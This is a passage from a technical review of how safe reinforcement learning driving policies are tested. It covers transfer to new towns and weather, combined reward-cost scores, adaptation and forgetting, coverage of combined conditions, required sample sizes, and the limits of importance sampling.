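| With constraint and opponent | 20,000 | 34.7 | 34.3 | 25.3 |
| With constraint | 200,000 | 42.5 | 36.1 | −17.8 |
| With constraint and opponent | 200,000 | 39.5 | 37.3 | 12.3 |

Training against the opponent reduced the average return by 7% in both cases and greatly improved the worst result. Longer training raised the average return of both policies but made their worst results worse, which a tester looking only at averages would have missed. The opponent did not help every algorithm, and after 20,000 steps it lowered PPO-Lagrangian's worst penalised return from −229 to −388.

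### Driving in unseen towns

*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tests an RL policy outside the town where it trained. During training, a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, rates how dangerous a scene is, and this rating forms part of the reward. The finished policy drives without that model. The method encourages safety only through the reward, so there is no cost limit to check.

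The researchers trained all policies in CARLA's Town 2, a small town with single-lane roads, among 20 each of cars, pedestrians, motorcycles and bicycles. They then tested the policies in that town and four others. Each policy received an overhead map drawn from the simulator's true labels, so a new town changed the road layout but introduced no detection errors. The table compares the method with ChatScene-PPO, which uses a hand-written reward for smooth driving, and VLM-RL, which compares images with fixed descriptions of safe and dangerous scenes.

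| Town | ChatScene-PPO: success | VLM-RL: success | DriveVLM-RL: success | ChatScene-PPO: collision speed (km/h) | VLM-RL: collision speed (km/h) | DriveVLM-RL: collision speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (training) | 40% | 40% | 57% | 6.1 | 10.1 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 30% | 3% | 3% | 4.9 | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 10% | 7% | 10% | 15.3 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| 4 | 10% | 17% | 7% | 15.2 | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 7% | 0% | 3% | 8.0 | 6.8 | 3.6 |

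DriveVLM-RL was the best of the three in Town 2, where it was trained, but the worst on average in the other towns, where its success rate was 5.8%, 90% lower than in Town 2. Huang and colleagues emphasise that it had the lowest collision speed in every unseen town. Slower collisions do less harm, but the car still collided in about 29% of drives in those towns, compared with 20% in Town 2. About two thirds of the drives in unseen towns ended without an arrival or a collision, presumably because the car stood still for too long or strayed more than 3 metres from the centre of its lane. Ending drives early also leaves less time for collisions.

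The collision speeds seem to mix severity with frequency, because training runs without a collision seem to be averaged in as zeros. VLM-RL's reported average in Town 5 is 6.8 km/h, but its results are consistent with a single collision in 30 drives. The spread between its three training runs is consistent with a collision at about 20 km/h in one run and zeros for the other two. A tester can avoid this by listing the speed of every collision and reporting the number of collisions separately.

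Unlike the *Fail2Drive* routes, the towns are not paired. Town 4 has a large highway and Town 5 has roads on several levels, so a lower score may reflect harder roads as well as unfamiliar ones. The earlier transfer tests between recorded datasets have the same problem. A policy trained in the new town and tested on the same routes would provide a baseline for comparison. Each success rate comes from 30 drives, so a rate of 3% is one successful drive.

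Traffic density changed the ranking again. In the training town with no other vehicles, DriveVLM-RL succeeded in 70% of drives, ChatScene-PPO in 90% and VLM-RL in 77%. With 20 vehicles, as in training, the rates were 57%, 40% and 40%, and with 40 vehicles they were 33%, 20% and 27%. Averaged over the three densities, the methods' success rates differ by only about five percentage points, even though DriveVLM-RL did worst on empty roads and best in traffic.

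### One score for reward and cost

Researchers often rank policies by a single score that combines reward and safety, but this can favour a policy that breaks its constraint. Suppose the score is reward minus 10 times cost, and the cost limit is 0.05. A policy with a reward of 60 and a cost of 0.02 scores 59.8. One with a reward of 66 and a cost of 0.40 scores 62 and ranks first, although its cost is eight times the limit. A larger multiplier would reverse this ranking, but a policy over the limit could still rank first if its reward were high enough.

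The problem gets worse when a policy can earn credit for staying below the limit. Besides the penalised return, Bossens and Nitanda report a signed version that adds points for unused cost. In the pole-balancing task, PPO-Lagrangian averaged 78.4 on this score after 200,000 steps, well above its average return of 41.0, because the cart stayed under its speed limit in most conditions. Its lowest signed score was −55.5. Since its return never fell below 33.8, it must have broken the limit in that condition, which the average does not show. Bossens and Nitanda suggest that the signed score can reward a margin of safety in conditions beyond those tested, but a margin on dry roads does not protect pedestrians on snowy ones.

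Combining two measures of success can also change a ranking. On the changed routes of *Fail2Drive*, SimLingo has a slightly higher combined score than HiP-AD (62.2 against 61.5), but HiP-AD succeeded more often. Neither score gives the number of collisions.

A tester can avoid these errors by first checking whether each policy stays within the cost limit in each condition, then comparing reward only among the policies that do. The tester also needs to set a minimum for progress. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, one method had no collisions in Town 2, but its car covered an average of only 3.6 metres.

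## Measuring adaptability

A robust policy that cannot detect the road's grip has to drive as slowly on dry asphalt as on ice. A policy that adapts can drive at normal speed on asphalt and slow down when the road becomes slippery, but the car is in danger until the policy has adjusted. A test of adaptability therefore measures how quickly the policy adjusts and how much harm the car causes in the meantime.

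### Inferring new conditions or training again

A network can adapt to new conditions by inferring them from recent observations, without changing its parameters (the numbers set during training). For example, if the car slows less than expected when it brakes, the network can infer that the road is slippery and choose lower speeds. Zhou and colleagues trained a drifting policy that adapts this way, starting with a guess of the friction value and correcting it at every step. A developer can also change the policy's parameters by training it further in the new conditions.

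| | Fixed network infers conditions | Policy trains further |
|---|---|---|
| Time to adapt | Seconds or minutes | Usually many drives |
| Main risks | Inference that comes too late, or is wrong in unfamiliar conditions | Collisions while learning, loss of earlier skills, unsafe updates |
| Tests | Change conditions during a drive, with parameters frozen | Count all costs during learning, return to old conditions, retest each updated version |

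A fixed network can infer road conditions only from its observations. At a steady speed on a straight road, a car uses little of its grip, so its motion looks the same on snow as on asphalt. Gentle braking at 1 m/s² also works on both. Unless the policy receives images of the road or measurements of wheel slip, it may not detect the snow until it needs to brake hard.

Further training changes a policy, which makes earlier test results unreliable, even if the policy passed 10,000 test drives the day before the update.

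### A change test

In a change test, the tester lets the policy drive until its performance is steady, then changes one condition, such as grip, traffic density or the driving style of other road users. The tester can make this change during a drive or between drives. A change during a drive is usually harder for the policy, because the car may already be travelling too fast for the new conditions.

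Suppose the cost is the number of collisions per kilometre, the limit is 0.02, and the policy averages 0.01 before the change. Over many repeated drives, its average costs in the first four kilometres after the change are 0.20, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.01.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First drop | Performance just before and just after the change | Cost rises from 0.01 to 0.20 |
| Recovery distance | Distance until the cost falls below the limit and stays there | 3 km |
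| Final performance | Cost and progress once they are steady again | Cost of 0.01, if it stays there |
| Excess cost | Σ max(0, cᵢ − d), where cᵢ is the cost in kilometre i and d the limit | 0.18 + 0.10 + 0.03 + 0 = 0.31 |

If 100 cars met this change, they would have 38 collisions in four kilometres, where the limit allows 8. The difference is 30, not the 31 implied by the excess cost, because the cars stay slightly below the limit in the last kilometre. The excess cost does not subtract this shortfall, since a safe kilometre does not undo an earlier collision.

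A policy that recovers sooner can cause more harm. In the next example, the fast learner maintains its speed and learns the new limits by crashing, while the cautious learner slows down at once and then gradually tries higher speeds.

| Policy | Cost in kilometres 1 to 6 | Recovery distance | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.40, 0.25, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2 km | 0.61 |
| Cautious learner | 0.05, 0.05, 0.04, 0.04, 0.03, 0.01 | 5 km | 0.11 |

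A tester who ranks the policies by recovery distance would choose the one with more than five times the excess cost. Published gains in safety and learning efficiency can also differ widely. For highway lane changes, *Sample-efficient Transfer Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Reward Shaping and Policy-Ratio Reweighting Strategy* (Huang, 2026) reports an advantage over other methods of more than 52.2% in safety but only 5.0% in learning efficiency.

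The tester needs two comparisons to interpret the results. Repeating the drives without the change shows how much cost would have occurred anyway. A policy trained from the start in the new conditions shows what is achievable. If that policy also has a cost of 0.05 per kilometre on ice, slow adaptation does not explain why the tested policy stays above the limit. The tester should also vary when the change happens, so that the policy can't learn that the ice always begins at the third kilometre.

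### Policies that infer the context

*Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents an early method for acting safely while inferring hidden conditions. A fixed model based on prior knowledge predicts the effect of each action. A neural network then predicts the fixed model's error from everything that has happened so far in the episode. If the fixed model predicts that half a second of braking will slow a car by 3.5 m/s, but the car has slowed by only 1 m/s each time, the network can learn to predict the 2.5 m/s shortfall.

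A planner uses the corrected forecast to simulate many sequences of actions. It heavily penalises a sequence if the probability of reaching an unsafe state exceeds a limit under either the corrected forecast or the fixed model alone. It then selects the sequence whose worst simulated outcomes have the best average, carries out its first action and plans again.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a pole balanced on a cart, with changing lengths and weights, and on a robot that hands medicine to a patient without touching them. They assume that conditions change only at the start of an episode, and that the designer knows in advance which states are safe. A designer can specify "no collision" in advance, but not a safe following distance, because that depends on how well the tires grip the road. The network also keeps training after each episode, so a tester would have to freeze it to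 measure how well it adapts through inference alone.

*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) adds a forecast of future contexts. The tests used a merging task in highway-env, where the context included traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise. After each drive, the context stayed the same with a set probability. A context lasts 20 drives on average at a probability of 0.95 and two at 0.50. The table gives results at 0.70, averaged over the RL algorithms DQN and PPO.

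| Version | Collision rate | Reward | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 17.52% | 10.47 | 19.36 |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% | 9.89 | 27.52 |
| Constraint based on current context | 2.74% | 10.91 | 16.33 |
| With forecast of future contexts | 2.03% | 10.51 | 15.75 |
| With forecast widened to allow for past errors | 0.21% | 11.73 | 13.78 |

The fixed constraint alone prevented most of the collisions, and forecasting helped much less than knowing the current context. It is also unclear why forecasting should help within a drive. The context stays the same for the whole drive, but the filter checks the car's position k time steps ahead against the context forecast for k drives ahead.

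Without the safety mechanism, DQN's collision rate rose from 5.6% in constant conditions to 19.1% when the context changed most often. This increase does not directly measure adaptation. A fixed policy without memory has the same collision rate in a given context no matter how often contexts change, so the increase must come from continued training or a different mix of contexts. Collision rates for the first, second and third drives after each change would show how quickly the policy recovers.

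Tomashevskiy also reports fewer collisions on three other road layouts, but one result may be mislabelled. The rates for the highway layout, 11.76% without the mechanism and 0.34% with it, exactly match the averages of the ten merge results given elsewhere in the paper. The row labelled "merge" has 14.76% and 1.88%. If the two labels were swapped, the mechanism worked least well on the highway.

### Comparing the speed of change with the speed of adaptation

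Another method compares how fast conditions are changing with how fast the policy can adapt. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, calculates the ratio

ρ = required adaptation speed / achievable adaptation speed

and tightens the constraints when ρ exceeds 1. The method, called LILAC+, also divides the remaining cost budget among the remaining steps. If a car has 0.10 of its budget left and 50 steps to go, each step may cost at most 0.002, or less if the predicted risk is high or ρ exceeds 1.

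The ratio may be low even when a large change is coming. The required speed is the predicted change in context divided by the number of steps, but the achievable speed is the full size of the largest recent change the system handled without emergency action. Suppose traffic density, on a scale from 0 to 1, is about to rise by 0.5 over ten steps, and the largest change handled so far was 0.3. The ratio is then 0.05/0.3, or about 0.17, although the coming change is larger than any the system has handled.

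In the merge task, LILAC+ averaged 1.55 violations, compared with 4.76 with a fixed constraint and 165.10 without constraints. Its reward was 8% lower than with the fixed constraint and 38% lower than without constraints. The system reads the current context from the simulator, so the test measures how well it responds to a known change, not how soon a real car would detect one.

### What regret and violation bounds mean

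In a non-stationary CMDP, the rewards, costs and dynamics can differ from one episode to the next. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, judge a learner by two sums over K episodes. Written for costs, they are

regret = Σ ( Jₖ(πₖ*) − Jₖ(πₖ) )

violation = Σ ( Cₖ(πₖ) − d )

Here πₖ is the policy used in episode k, and πₖ* is the best policy that meets the limit in that episode's conditions. Regret is the reward lost by not knowing those conditions in advance. If a bound on regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, K, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The bound that Wei and colleagues prove for problems with finitely many states grows with K^(4/5), so halving the bound on the average loss takes 32 times as many episodes.

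They also prove zero violation after enough episodes, but safe drives can cancel harmful ones in this sum. If the limit is 0.02, ten drives that each have a cost of 0.52, followed by 500 that each have a cost of 0.01, add up to zero violation, even though the first ten caused about five collisions. Positive violation avoids this by adding up only the amounts above the limit, and it matches the excess cost in a change test. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* that regret and positive violation can both stay within a bound that grows with √T + C, where T is the number of episodes and C measures how much the environment changes.

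These guarantees depend on assumptions that often fail in traffic:

- **Limited change.** Wei and colleagues' regret bound also grows with B^(1/3), where B is the sum of all changes between episodes. If the weather changes every tenth drive, B grows in proportion to K, and the bound grows faster than the largest possible regret. It then guarantees nothing.
- **A policy with room to spare.** In every episode, some policy must stay below the cost limit by a fixed margin. No such policy exists if unavoidable collisions alone exceed the limit. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) can do without this margin only if the learner knows in advance how much the constraint and the dynamics will change.
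- **Enough episodes.** Even for a toy problem with two states, two actions and ten steps per episode, the condition for zero violation requires more than 10⁴⁰ episodes.
- **Harmless exploration.** The algorithm regularly discards its estimates and assumes that every action is rewarding and safe until it has tried it. On a road, it would have to test dangerous actions again after each reset.

Stradi and colleagues cite a proof that if rewards and constraints can change arbitrarily, no algorithm can keep both regret and constraint violations growing more slowly than the number of episodes, even when regret is measured against one fixed policy that meets the constraints on average. If the comparison policy can change over time, no worst-case bound is possible without extra assumptions, according to *Bandits in Flux* (2026).

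### Learning without forgetting

A policy that trains on snow all winter may drive worse when the roads are dry again. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez et al., 2026) addresses this problem in its definition of safe continual RL. The policy must meet the cost limit in current and all earlier conditions, and its reward in earlier conditions may fall by at most a set amount.

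The tests used simulated robots rather than cars. In one task, a two-legged running robot has a speed limit and loses or regains a leg every million time steps. The learning algorithm is told when each change happens. Forgetting is the drop in the robot's reward when it returns to an earlier condition, divided by the range of rewards.

| Method | Final reward | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
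| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 |
| PPO with protected parameters | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 |

The last two methods use elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to parameters that were important for earlier tasks. Safe EWC also subtracts five times the cost from the reward, which brings back the difficulty of choosing a penalty. Its average cost is lower than CPO's, but this advantage is uncertain because the standard deviation of its cost, 452, is larger than the average.

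This measure of forgetting uses only reward, so a robot that returns to an old task and runs just as far, but breaks the speed limit more often, appears to have forgotten nothing. A tester can apply the same calculation to cost. If a car ended its last dry season with a cost of 0.01 per kilometre and starts the next one at 0.06, it has lost some of its ability to drive safely.

A low cost can also mean that the policy has stopped doing its task. In another test, a robot arm had to push buttons and close drawers without tipping over a mug. Among the four algorithms that used neither EWC nor stored past experience, a Lagrangian method with a faster multiplier update had the lowest cost but succeeded only 1% of the time. PPO succeeded 89% of the time, with about six times the cost.

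### Transfer to new towns and weather

In *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Uddin, Raza and colleagues (2026) apply further training to city driving. They trained a policy with SAC in CARLA's Town 10, with heavy rain at night, dense fog and moderate to heavy traffic. The policy's input is a graph that links the car to other vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights, and gives more weight to those that are near and reliably detected.

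SAC normally encourages some randomness in its actions so that the policy explores. Uddin and colleagues reduce this randomness when uncertainty is high. They measure uncertainty by combining noise in the observations with disagreement among several critics, the networks that estimate future reward. They expect this to make the car cautious in fog, but less random driving is not necessarily slower. If the policy's preferred action is to continue at 50 km/h, the car will do so more consistently. The critics also operate only during training, so the finished car can't use their disagreement to detect unfamiliar conditions.

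For transfer, they train the policy to keep its actions, its attention to other road users and its uncertainty similar in the old and new towns. They also use meta-learning, which looks for starting parameters that need only a few updates to suit a new task. Keeping actions similar makes sense if new weather affects only the camera image. If the weather also reduces grip, the car needs to act differently, and training it to keep its actions similar hinders adaptation.

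| Version | Collisions per km | Driving score in Town 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.006 | 214.3 |
| Without reduced randomness | 0.008 | 206.7 |
| Without several critics | 0.009 | 208.1 |
| Without matching between towns | 0.006 | 194.1 |
| Without meta-learning | 0.006 | 200.8 |

The matching and meta-learning raised the driving score but left the collision rate unchanged. In Town 2, the full method succeeded in 85.0% of drives, compared with 80.3% for the source-domain policy. The policy succeeded in 91.2% of drives in the town where it had trained and in every drive in Town 5 without any further training, so the Town 5 test was probably easier.

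Some of the Town 2 figures are hard to reconcile. Collisions, road departures and timeouts together occurred 0.009 times per kilometre, while 15% of drives failed. If each failure involved one of these events, the average drive would have been about 17 kilometres long, which is implausible in such a small town. The reported infraction score is 0.94, but its formula gives about 0.61.

These results show how the car drives before or after adaptation. A change test would also count the collisions during the updates in Town 2 and the drives the policy needed to recover.

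### Slowing down and stopping

A car that slows down when it enters fog has adapted, even if it learns nothing new. Slowing down gives it more time to detect the conditions and reduces the harm if it makes a mistake. Tomashevskiy's forecasting method also brakes when it finds no action that satisfies its constraints. A tester should count such responses as successful only if the new conditions justify them.

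Adaptability should be measured against a policy that knows the new conditions, not against the same drive on a dry road. In the earlier example of a car that must stop within 25 metres, the highest safe speed on snow is 32 km/h. A car that slows to 30 km/h has adapted well, while one that slows only to 45 km/h is still too fast and one that slows to 10 km/h is slower than it needs to be.

The tester should also restore the original conditions to see whether the car readjusts. Suppose a car slows from 50 to 30 km/h for one kilometre of fog, which adds 48 seconds. If it stays at 30 km/h for the next three clear kilometres, it loses another 144 seconds without good reason.

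Stopping can create a danger. On snow with a friction coefficient of 0.2, a following car at 50 km/h needs 56 metres to stop, including half a second of reaction time. If fog limits the view to 40 metres, it will hit a car stopped in the lane unless there is room to steer around it. The tester therefore has to record where the car stops and continue the simulation afterwards, so that collisions from behind count too.

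Cost per kilometre also breaks down when a car stops, because it covers no more distance. The tester can instead follow every car for a fixed time, such as ten minutes after the change, and report the share of drives with each outcome:

| Outcome | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Car reaches the goal at a suitable speed | Success |
| Car reaches the goal after unnecessary delay | Success, with the delay reported |
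| Car stops in a safe place because it can't continue safely | Safe stop, reported separately from success |
| Car stops in a safe place although it could continue | Failure to make progress |
| Car stops in a traffic lane or junction without needing to | Safety failure, even without a collision |
| Car collides | Collision, with the impact speed reported |

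## Combining conditions and deciding how many test drives are enough

Paired tests and change tests usually alter one condition at a time, but some dangers appear only when several conditions occur together. Suppose a car approaches a junction at 8 m/s with a reaction time of half a second, and a pedestrian steps into its lane 18 metres ahead and stands still. On dry asphalt the car stops within 9 metres, however crowded the junction is. On snow (μ = 0.2) it needs about 20 metres to stop, but if the next lane is empty, it has room to move about 3 metres sideways and avoid the pedestrian. On snow at a crowded junction where nobody steps out, it follows the traffic. When snow, crowding and a pedestrian in the lane occur together, other cars block the next lane, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 11 km/h. A tester who combined only two of these conditions at a time would record no collision.

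Some evidence suggests that real driving software fails in this way. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes encounters between simulated vehicles by their time to collision, distance and relative speed, and reports that failures rarely came from one extreme value. In one scenario, failures followed gaps of 3.3 metres or less combined with low relative speeds. But predictions based on these three measures were poor, with 59% to 88% false alarms, and the measures don't cover the road or the weather.

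### Counting the combinations

A small test suite might vary five things:

| Category | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | Light, moderate, busy, congested | 4 |
| Road surface | Dry, wet, snow, ice | 4 |
| Visibility | Clear day, night, fog | 3 |
| Behaviour of others | Ordinary, sudden braking, forced cut-in, pedestrian steps out, cyclist swerves | 5 |
| Road layout | Straight street, bend, T-junction, crossroads, roundabout, roadworks | 6 |

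This gives 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 × 6 = 1,440 combinations. To save time, a tester can use pairwise coverage, a smaller set of drives in which every pair of values, such as snow with fog or a cut-in with a roundabout, occurs at least once. This takes at least 30 drives, because there are 5 × 6 = 30 pairs of behaviour and layout and each drive contains only one of them. A well-chosen set of 30 also covers all the other pairs.

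*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) uses the general form of this idea, the covering array, which is the smallest set of tests that contains every combination of t values from different categories. The cost rises quickly with t:

| t | Combinations to cover | Minimum number of drives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 191 | 30 |
| 3 | 818 | At least 120 |
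| 4 | 1,728 | At least 480 |
| 5 | 1,440 | 1,440 |

Pairwise coverage can miss the danger in the opening example. A set of 30 drives can cover at most 30 of the 80 combinations of density, surface and behaviour, so a pedestrian, snow and heavy traffic may never occur in the same drive.

How large t should be depends on how many conditions must combine to cause a typical failure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied this for ordinary software between 1999 and 2004. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors caused most failures and that progressively fewer involved three or more. In several studies, tests of all combinations of four to six factors found every fault that exhaustive testing had found.

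These results may not carry over to a driving policy. A fault in ordinary software usually appears whenever its conditions are met, but a policy may crash in only some of the drives under the same conditions. If it crashes in 20% of drives with snow, heavy traffic and a pedestrian, a single drive has an 80% chance of not revealing the problem. The labels are also coarse. A policy that copes with snow at μ = 0.3 may fail at μ = 0.2, but the suite labels both "snow".

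Input coverage is still useful because there are few alternatives. Software testers often measure which lines or branches of a program their tests have run, but they learn little from this about a neural network, which does much the same calculations for every input. NIST suggests that input coverage may be the only way to judge whether an autonomous system has been tested enough.

Some combinations are impossible, such as a cut-in on an empty road. *ComOpT* (2021) describes a tool that leaves these out, chooses the new tests that add the most coverage, and searches a map for places that fit them, such as T-junctions with pedestrian crossings. In simulated tests of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, the tool found cases in which the car hit pedestrians on a crossing or could not complete a simple right turn.

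*WM-Cov* (2026) combines coverage of single values and of pairs into one score:

Cov = α Σ w_d Cov_d + (1 − α) Cov_pair

Here Cov_d is the share of values in category d that the tests include, w_d is the weight of that category, Cov_pair is the share of pairs they include, and α sets the balance between the two parts. With α = 0.5, a suite that includes every value but only 40% of the pairs scores 0.70, which makes it sound more thorough than it is. Type of failure is also one of the categories, so a policy that rarely fails leaves some failure types uncovered, which lowers its score. To compare policies, a tester should measure coverage only on conditions chosen before the drive.

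### Where the categories come from

A coverage figure depends on the list of categories. If the list leaves out roadworks, a suite can reach 100% without a single traffic cone. Standard lists of operating conditions reduce this risk. ISO (2023), the international standards body, published one as ISO 34503, which divides an operational design domain (ODD) into three groups:

| Group in ISO 34503 | Some of its entries | Categories in the example suite |
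|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Lanes, edges, road surface, junctions, temporary structures | Road surface, road layout |
| Environmental conditions | Rain, snowfall, wind, particles in the air, light, connectivity | Visibility |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users, the vehicle itself | Traffic density |

The last column leaves out the behaviour of other road users because, under the standard, a tester first derives conditions from the ODD and then adds behaviour from a separate library. The tester must also compare the finished set of scenarios with the ODD to find gaps in coverage. ISO also considers testing outside the ODD important, to check that the system isn't used where it wasn't designed to work.

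The standard does not give test procedures for the conditions it lists, so it does not specify how many drives each condition needs. It also states that no practical ODD definition covers everything a vehicle may meet where it is used.

### What a collision-free test proves

Suppose a policy completes 100 independent drives without a collision. If its true collision rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. At p = 3%, the chance is just under 5%, so a tester can rule out rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 2%. For n drives without a collision, the limit is

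p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 1,000 drives it falls to about 0.3%. The table lists how many drives a tester needs to show that the rate is below a given limit.

| Limit on collisions per drive | Drives needed with no collision | Drives needed with one collision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

These numbers apply to a single condition. At 299 drives for each of the 1,440 combinations, the example suite needs 430,560 drives. If each lasts a minute and the simulator runs one at a time at normal speed, the test takes 299 days.

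The drives also have to be independent. If a tester runs 10 scenes ten times each, and the policy and traffic behave almost identically every time, the 100 drives contain little more information than 10. The formula gives a limit of 26% for 10 drives, compared with 3% for 100. The formula also works only for events that either happen or don't. When cost varies in size, a few severe drives can dominate the average, and a small sample may contain none of them.

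### Variation between training runs

Training the same method again with different random numbers produces a different policy. Suppose a researcher trains a method five times, tests each policy in 1,000 drives, and measures collision rates of 0.4%, 0.5%, 0.5%, 0.6% and 8%. The average is 2%. If the researcher pools all 5,000 drives as though one policy had driven them, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 2.4%, which contains none of the five rates. An interval based on the spread between the five policies runs from zero to about 6%.

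Variation between drives matters most to someone who will use one finished policy, because it determines how accurately the test measures that policy. Anyone who wants to reuse the method or compare it with another also needs to know how much results vary between training runs. More drives reduce the uncertainty from variation between drives but not from variation between training runs, so a report needs to give the number of training runs, the number of drives per policy, and the result of each training run.

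Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) used *CRAX*, a set of eight simulated robot tasks, to measure how many training runs a comparison needs. CRAX runs thousands of copies of a task at once on a graphics processor. They trained seven safe RL methods and an unconstrained one 20 times each on the easiest version of every task. On average, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean score with two training runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. It narrowed slowly after that, and on the hardest tasks it was still about ±30% after 20 runs.

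An interval from a few runs can also be narrow by chance. On two tasks, the interval was narrower after three runs than after 20, because the first three happened to give similar results.

Such experiments are practical because CRAX is fast. It reached about a million simulation steps per second on two tasks and 340,000 on a third, which is 25 to 180 times the peak speed of Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used successor to Safety Gym. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their full evaluation, which takes two weeks on one graphics processor, would take nearly a year on Safety-Gymnasium.

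At a million steps per second, the 430,560 drives in the example would take about four minutes, assuming each second of driving is ten steps. No current city simulator in the studies described here runs nearly that fast. CRAX has no roads or traffic, and its robots normally receive numbers rather than camera images. When three of the safe RL methods and the unconstrained one had to learn from images instead, all four failed to learn five of the eight tasks.

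Average cost and rare collisions need different sample sizes. Tomilin and colleagues test each finished policy in 128 episodes and count it as safe if its average cost is below 25. This test is reasonable for costs that build up in nearly every episode. But if the cost were a rare collision, 128 episodes without one would still be consistent with a collision rate of 2.3%.

### Making dangerous events more frequent

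Even a fast simulator spends most of its time on uneventful driving. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) puts the crash rate of average US drivers at 1.9 per million miles. To demonstrate a lower rate with 95% confidence, a car would have to drive about 1.6 million miles without a crash, and do so again after every change to its software.

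Importance sampling shortens the test by making dangerous events more frequent and then correcting for the change. The estimated crash rate is

(1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) W(xᵢ), with W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

where n is the number of test drives, I(xᵢ) is 1 if drive i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, P(x) is the probability of that course of events in ordinary traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the test. When other vehicles make a series of choices, W is the product of this ratio over all of them.

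Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in 1 of 1,000 ordinary drives and the policy crashes in 2% of those cut-ins. Its true crash rate is 1 in 50,000. The tester makes cut-ins happen in half of all test drives, so each drive with a cut-in has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 1,000 test drives there are about 500 cut-ins and 10 crashes, and the estimate is 10 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000. In ordinary traffic, the tester would need about 500,000 drives to record 10 crashes.

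Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when a surrounding vehicle should do something dangerous, and with what probability. The rest of the time, the vehicles behave as they do in recorded traffic. Training discards moments that carry no information about crashes and joins the critical ones together. In a separate experiment where the network only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the network learned the task, which it could not do from the full data.

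Feng and colleagues then counted how many tests each approach needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Importance sampling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

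In the last two tests, a real car drove on an empty track and reacted to virtual vehicles. Feng and colleagues summarise the results as a speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times. The counts cover only the test drives, not the simulations needed to train the network.

The highway result has strong support because the researchers also simulated 234 million drives in ordinary traffic and obtained the same crash rate, within the precision of the test. No car can drive 25 million times around a track, so the comparison figures for the tracks must be calculated. Measuring a crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence takes about 30 crashes, so the number of ordinary tests needed is 30 divided by the estimated rate. If importance sampling underestimates that rate, the calculated speed-up becomes larger, so a large speed-up on the track is not evidence that the estimate is right.

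The estimate also depends on how well the simulated traffic matches real traffic. If dangerous cut-ins happen in 3 of 1,000 real drives but only 1 of 1,000 simulated ones, the estimate is a third of the true value. The study varied only road layouts and vehicle movements. Feng and colleagues write that weather could be added, but this would require large amounts of driving data for each kind of weather. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies dense reinforcement learning to adaptive test environments.

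### When the estimate is too low

Importance sampling can give a badly wrong result with no sign of trouble. Suppose the policy in the cut-in example has a second, unknown weakness. In 1 of 1,000 ordinary drives, the car ahead brakes hard on snow, and the policy crashes in 10% of these. The true crash rate is then 12 in 100,000. But the test concentrates on cut-ins, and hard braking on snow occurs in only 1 of 100,000 test drives.

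In 999 out of 1,000 repetitions of the test, no crash of the second kind occurs, and the estimate stays near 2 in 100,000, a sixth of the true rate. In the remaining repetition, one such crash occurs with a weight of 0.001/0.00001 = 100, and the estimate jumps to about 10%. The average over all repetitions is correct, so the method is statistically unbiased, but a tester who runs the test once will almost certainly get a figure that is far too low. The standard error calculated from the ten cut-in crashes is also misleadingly small, at about a third of the estimate.

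Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove that this can happen. In their example, a random number causes a failure if it is very high or very low, but the test samples only around the high values. The estimate settles at the probability of the high values alone, with a small reported error. If the number follows a standard normal distribution and failures occur above 4 and below −3.2, the estimate is about 23 times too low. They warn that common methods for automatically finding dangerous cases carry this risk when nobody can analyse the system from the inside, as is normally the case with a neural network.

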